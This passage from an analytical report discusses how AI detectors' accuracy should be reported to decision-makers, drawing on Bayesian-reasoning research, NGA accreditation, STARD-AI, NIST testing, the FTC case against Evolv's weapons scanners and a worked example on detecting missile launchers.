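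A larger body of evidence also shows that counts help, but most people still fail with them. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 4 percent of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24 percent when given counts. In their own study, Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation.

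People may also misunderstand results without noticing. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30 percent of people given counts interpreted the results correctly, compared with almost nobody given percentages, yet the two groups rated the information about equally useful. An agency could therefore check a briefing by asking officials how many of the next 100 alarms will be real. Asking whether they found the briefing clear wouldn't show whether they understood it.

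These experiments required people to work out the precision themselves, and the 24 percent is a good reason for a report to print it instead of leaving readers to derive it from recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate. The 24 percent is not an estimate of how many readers would understand a printed statement such as "8 of 108 alarms are real". The experiments also don't show how much printing "8 of 108" improves on printing "7 percent".

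The counts must also come from one population. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines natural frequencies as counts that preserve base rates. "80 of 100 launchers and 2 of 1,000 empty tiles" uses whole numbers but gives each group its own total, so a reader cannot see how rare launchers are. A tree diagram can keep the groups in proportion by dividing one day's search into tiles with and without launchers, then dividing each group by whether the detector raised an alarm. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that such trees help.

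Readers also need to know how precision changes with the base rate. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* treats working this out as a separate skill from calculating precision for one set of figures. The specimen gives the precision for 1, 10 and 100 launchers, so readers don't have to work it out themselves.

None of these experiments tested officials or commanders. Physicians are probably the best comparison, because they interpret test results as part of their work, and most of them cannot calculate precision unaided. Seniority and experience are therefore unlikely to be enough. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft were closer to commanders, but that experiment measured how often they followed advice, not whether they understood error rates.

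Researchers could easily test directly whether a better presentation leads to better decisions, which matters more than whether officers can do the arithmetic. They could give some officers the specimen, some the same facts as percentages, and some only the phrase "95 percent accurate", then ask each group how many analysts to assign and whether to treat unflagged land as empty after snow.

### What existing rules require

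NGA's rules are the closest to the search for launchers. In September 2024 it launched a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for satellite imagery and similar data. According to NGA (2024), the scheme evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its model. Whitworth said good models matter because a wrong identification could force the country to apologise. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reports that the agency hoped to set a common standard for the whole Defense Department.

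The announcement gives no maximum false-alarm rate and no list of weather, terrain or sensors that a test must cover. The full criteria may include both. But an outsider who learns only that NGA has accredited a model doesn't know how many false alarms it raises or whether anyone tested it in snow.

The scheme has since become more important commercially. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 2026 campaign that invited companies to have their models validated in 90 days. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) gives the campaign's closing date as 21 July. Accreditation could help companies win contracts, because buyers would consider their models vetted for operational use. "Accredited" could then become a headline claim like "95 percent accurate", so buyers should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

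The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems lets the choice of measures depend on the mission. This is sensible for a department with many kinds of system, but a programme could follow the guidebook and still use accuracy as its main measure. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data and how people work with it. Those questions should uncover many of the untested conditions, but commanders would also have to ask how many false alarms to expect each day.

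Medicine has a more detailed reporting standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) lists the minimum that studies of diagnostic AI should report. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the list. The 2015 version already listed confidence intervals and a table comparing test results with the truth. A reader can use that table to calculate the test's precision in the study and estimate it at another base rate.

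STARD-AI also covers the review process to some extent. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a completed form, shows that authors must explain the test's intended use and its place in the workflow. But the title or abstract needs only one measure of accuracy. In medicine, recall and specificity both count as measures of accuracy, so an author can meet that requirement with a high recall and report the false alarms only in the results, where people who read just the abstract won't see them.

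The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a report can follow it fully even if the detector is poor. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* adds that the standard's length may discourage authors from using it, that AI may change faster than the standard does, and that it works only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

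In its tests of face-recognition software, NIST fixes the false-positive rate and compares how often each algorithm misses a match at that rate. This prevents a developer from improving recall by accepting more false matches. NIST also reports results separately for different kinds of photograph, such as posed portraits and pictures from border crossings. A police force would still have to convert the rates into false alerts per day for its own cameras, crowd and watchlist, and NIST's photographs may differ from what the force's cameras record.

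Like NIST, an agency searching for launchers could compare detectors at a fixed number of false alarms, such as 100 per 50,000 square kilometres, and report recall separately for clear weather and snow. In the specimen, the threshold stays the same in snow and false alarms triple. If the agency raised the threshold enough to keep false alarms at 100 in snow, recall there would probably fall below 40 percent.

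### The case against Evolv

The US company Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields to find weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and other buildings. It advertised that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and produce fewer false alarms than metal detectors.

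The complaint describes an October 2022 incident in which a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and its false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. That presumably means that half of the people scanned set off a false alarm. If it meant that half of the alarms were false, the other half would have been caused by weapons, which would be very surprising at a school.

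Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains the problem as a choice of threshold. The complaint alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at stricter settings false positives rose until the promised convenience largely disappeared. Evolv could not offer both reliable detection and convenience at one setting. The FTC's summary misstates this trade-off at one point by describing a more sensitive setting as an attempt to reduce false positives.

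The second accusation concerned a test that Evolv called "fully independent". Ferguson writes that, according to the complaint, Evolv helped the testing centre design the experiment and worked with it to remove negative information from the report. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanner performed relatively well, and withheld a 52-page version, which showed that the scanner detected knives only 58 percent of the time and missed some small handguns. An evaluation should therefore name whoever designed, paid for and edited it.

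Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about weapons detection, false-alarm rates or test results only if they are not misleading and it has "Competent and Reliable Evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts, which affected about 4 percent of the company's installed scanners.

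Evolv Technology stressed in *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024) that the case was about past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the core effectiveness of its products. The order sets no minimum recall and lets Evolv keep selling its scanners. But the complaint alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, so the dispute was about performance as well as marketing.

The order binds only Evolv and those acting with it. Because the company settled, no court decided whether a correct accuracy figure can mislead customers by hiding false alarms. The requirement that claims be "non-misleading" might cover such a figure, but the FTC mainly alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims.

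An official figure can be correct and still easy to misread, as in a trial of Evolv's weapons scanners in the New York subway in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, with 118 false positives, and found 12 knives but no guns. The police gave the false-positive rate as 4.29 percent, which is the share of all scans that were false positives. If the knives were the only correct alarms, 118 of the 130 alarms, or 91 percent, were false. Police would not say whether the knives were illegal, so fewer than 12 alarms may have been useful.

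Finding no guns in 2,749 scans is weak evidence that the trial was "objectively a failure", as the Legal Aid Society called it. By the rule of three, even a perfect scanner might have found none if as many as one rider in about 900 had been carrying a gun. The results also don't show whether anyone carried a gun past a scanner unnoticed. Officers could have measured recall by carrying test weapons through the scanners.

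The false alarms are stronger evidence against expanding the trial, because scanning a million riders at the same rate would produce about 43,000 of them. The police statement did not include how long each screening took, how many officers were needed or how many riders refused, so the public couldn't judge the burden of those alarms.

### Unknown base rates, secrecy and delay

An agency that does not know how many targets a new region contains cannot give a single figure for precision, but it can give a range. A rough estimate of the kind Cazares recommends may be enough to tell 1 launcher from 100. The number of false alarms hardly depends on the number of targets. In clear weather, the specimen detector raises about 100 false alarms a day whether the area has 1 launcher or 100, so the agency can plan its staffing before it knows the base rate.

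Using the detector will then improve the estimate. If the analyst normally confirms seven of every ten launchers present and has been confirming seven a day, the area probably contains about ten. This works only while the rate stays at 70 percent, so a run of snowy days that lowers the rate could make the estimate too low.

Secrecy is a more serious objection for military detectors. An enemy who learned that the detector misses six launchers in ten in snow could wait for snow before moving its launchers. But a commander can have the full report without the public seeing it. The most useful detail for an enemy is probably the exact design of a net or decoy that worked, which the commander doesn't need. Testers could put the design in a restricted annex and keep the drop in detections, from eight launchers to five, in the main report.

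Secrecy also protects developers from criticism. A scanner company could argue that attackers would benefit from knowing which handguns its product had missed. But a school choosing a scanner needed to know that the scanner had detected only 58 percent of knives in a test. If a report has to be kept from the public, buyers and independent inspectors should still be able to read all of it.

The last objection is that so much testing would delay useful tools, which is close to Pierson's argument for faster adoption. If analysts find one launcher a day without the specimen detector and confirm seven a day with it, a 90-day delay in clear weather does lose 540 confirmed sightings.

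Most of the report, however, requires little extra testing. Developers already know the threshold, the number of test images and the conditions they haven't tried. An agency could approve the detector for clear weather, write "not tested" under snow and deception, and set an early expiry date for the approval while it tests them. Finding enough targets in bad weather and hiring a red team are expensive, but the agency should do both before it relies on the detector in those conditions.

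### One number for one decision

Leaders with many decisions to make want one number, and they have good reason to. Even Whitworth told The Cipher Brief, "We all want a report card", although the figure he then gave was for speed. A single number can be honest if it comes with the decision it is meant for. From the specimen, an adviser could choose among these:

| Decision | Number to give | Clear | Snow |
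|---|---|---|---|
| How many analysts to assign | alarms per day | 108 | 304 |
| Whether checking the alarms is worth the effort | alarms checked per launcher confirmed | 15 | 101 |
| Whether to send a drone to a place the analyst has accepted | accepted alarms that are real | 7 of 12 | 3 of 18 |
| Whether to treat unflagged land as empty | launchers that raised no alarm | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each number measures only one aspect of a detector's performance. A detector could have a better figure in the third row by flagging only the most obvious launchers, but it would then have a worse figure in the fourth.

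For a decision about money, an adviser can combine hits and false alarms by expressing both in the same unit:

daily benefit = launchers confirmed × value of each − alarms × cost of a check

If the commander would accept 50 checks to confirm one launcher, reviewing every alarm has a net benefit of 7 × 50 − 108 = 242 checks on a clear day and 3 × 50 − 304 = −154 on a snowy day, so it is worthwhile only in clear weather. If the commander would accept 200 checks, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile in snow too, with a net benefit of 3 × 200 − 304 = 296. The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms that the analyst accepts as real. If anyone might act on those alarms, the adviser would have to subtract that harm.

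Over a year with 300 clear days and 65 snowy ones, the analyst would confirm an average of about 6.3 launchers a day. That figure is reasonable for deciding whether to pay for the detector for another year, but a commander planning for a week of snow should expect three a day.
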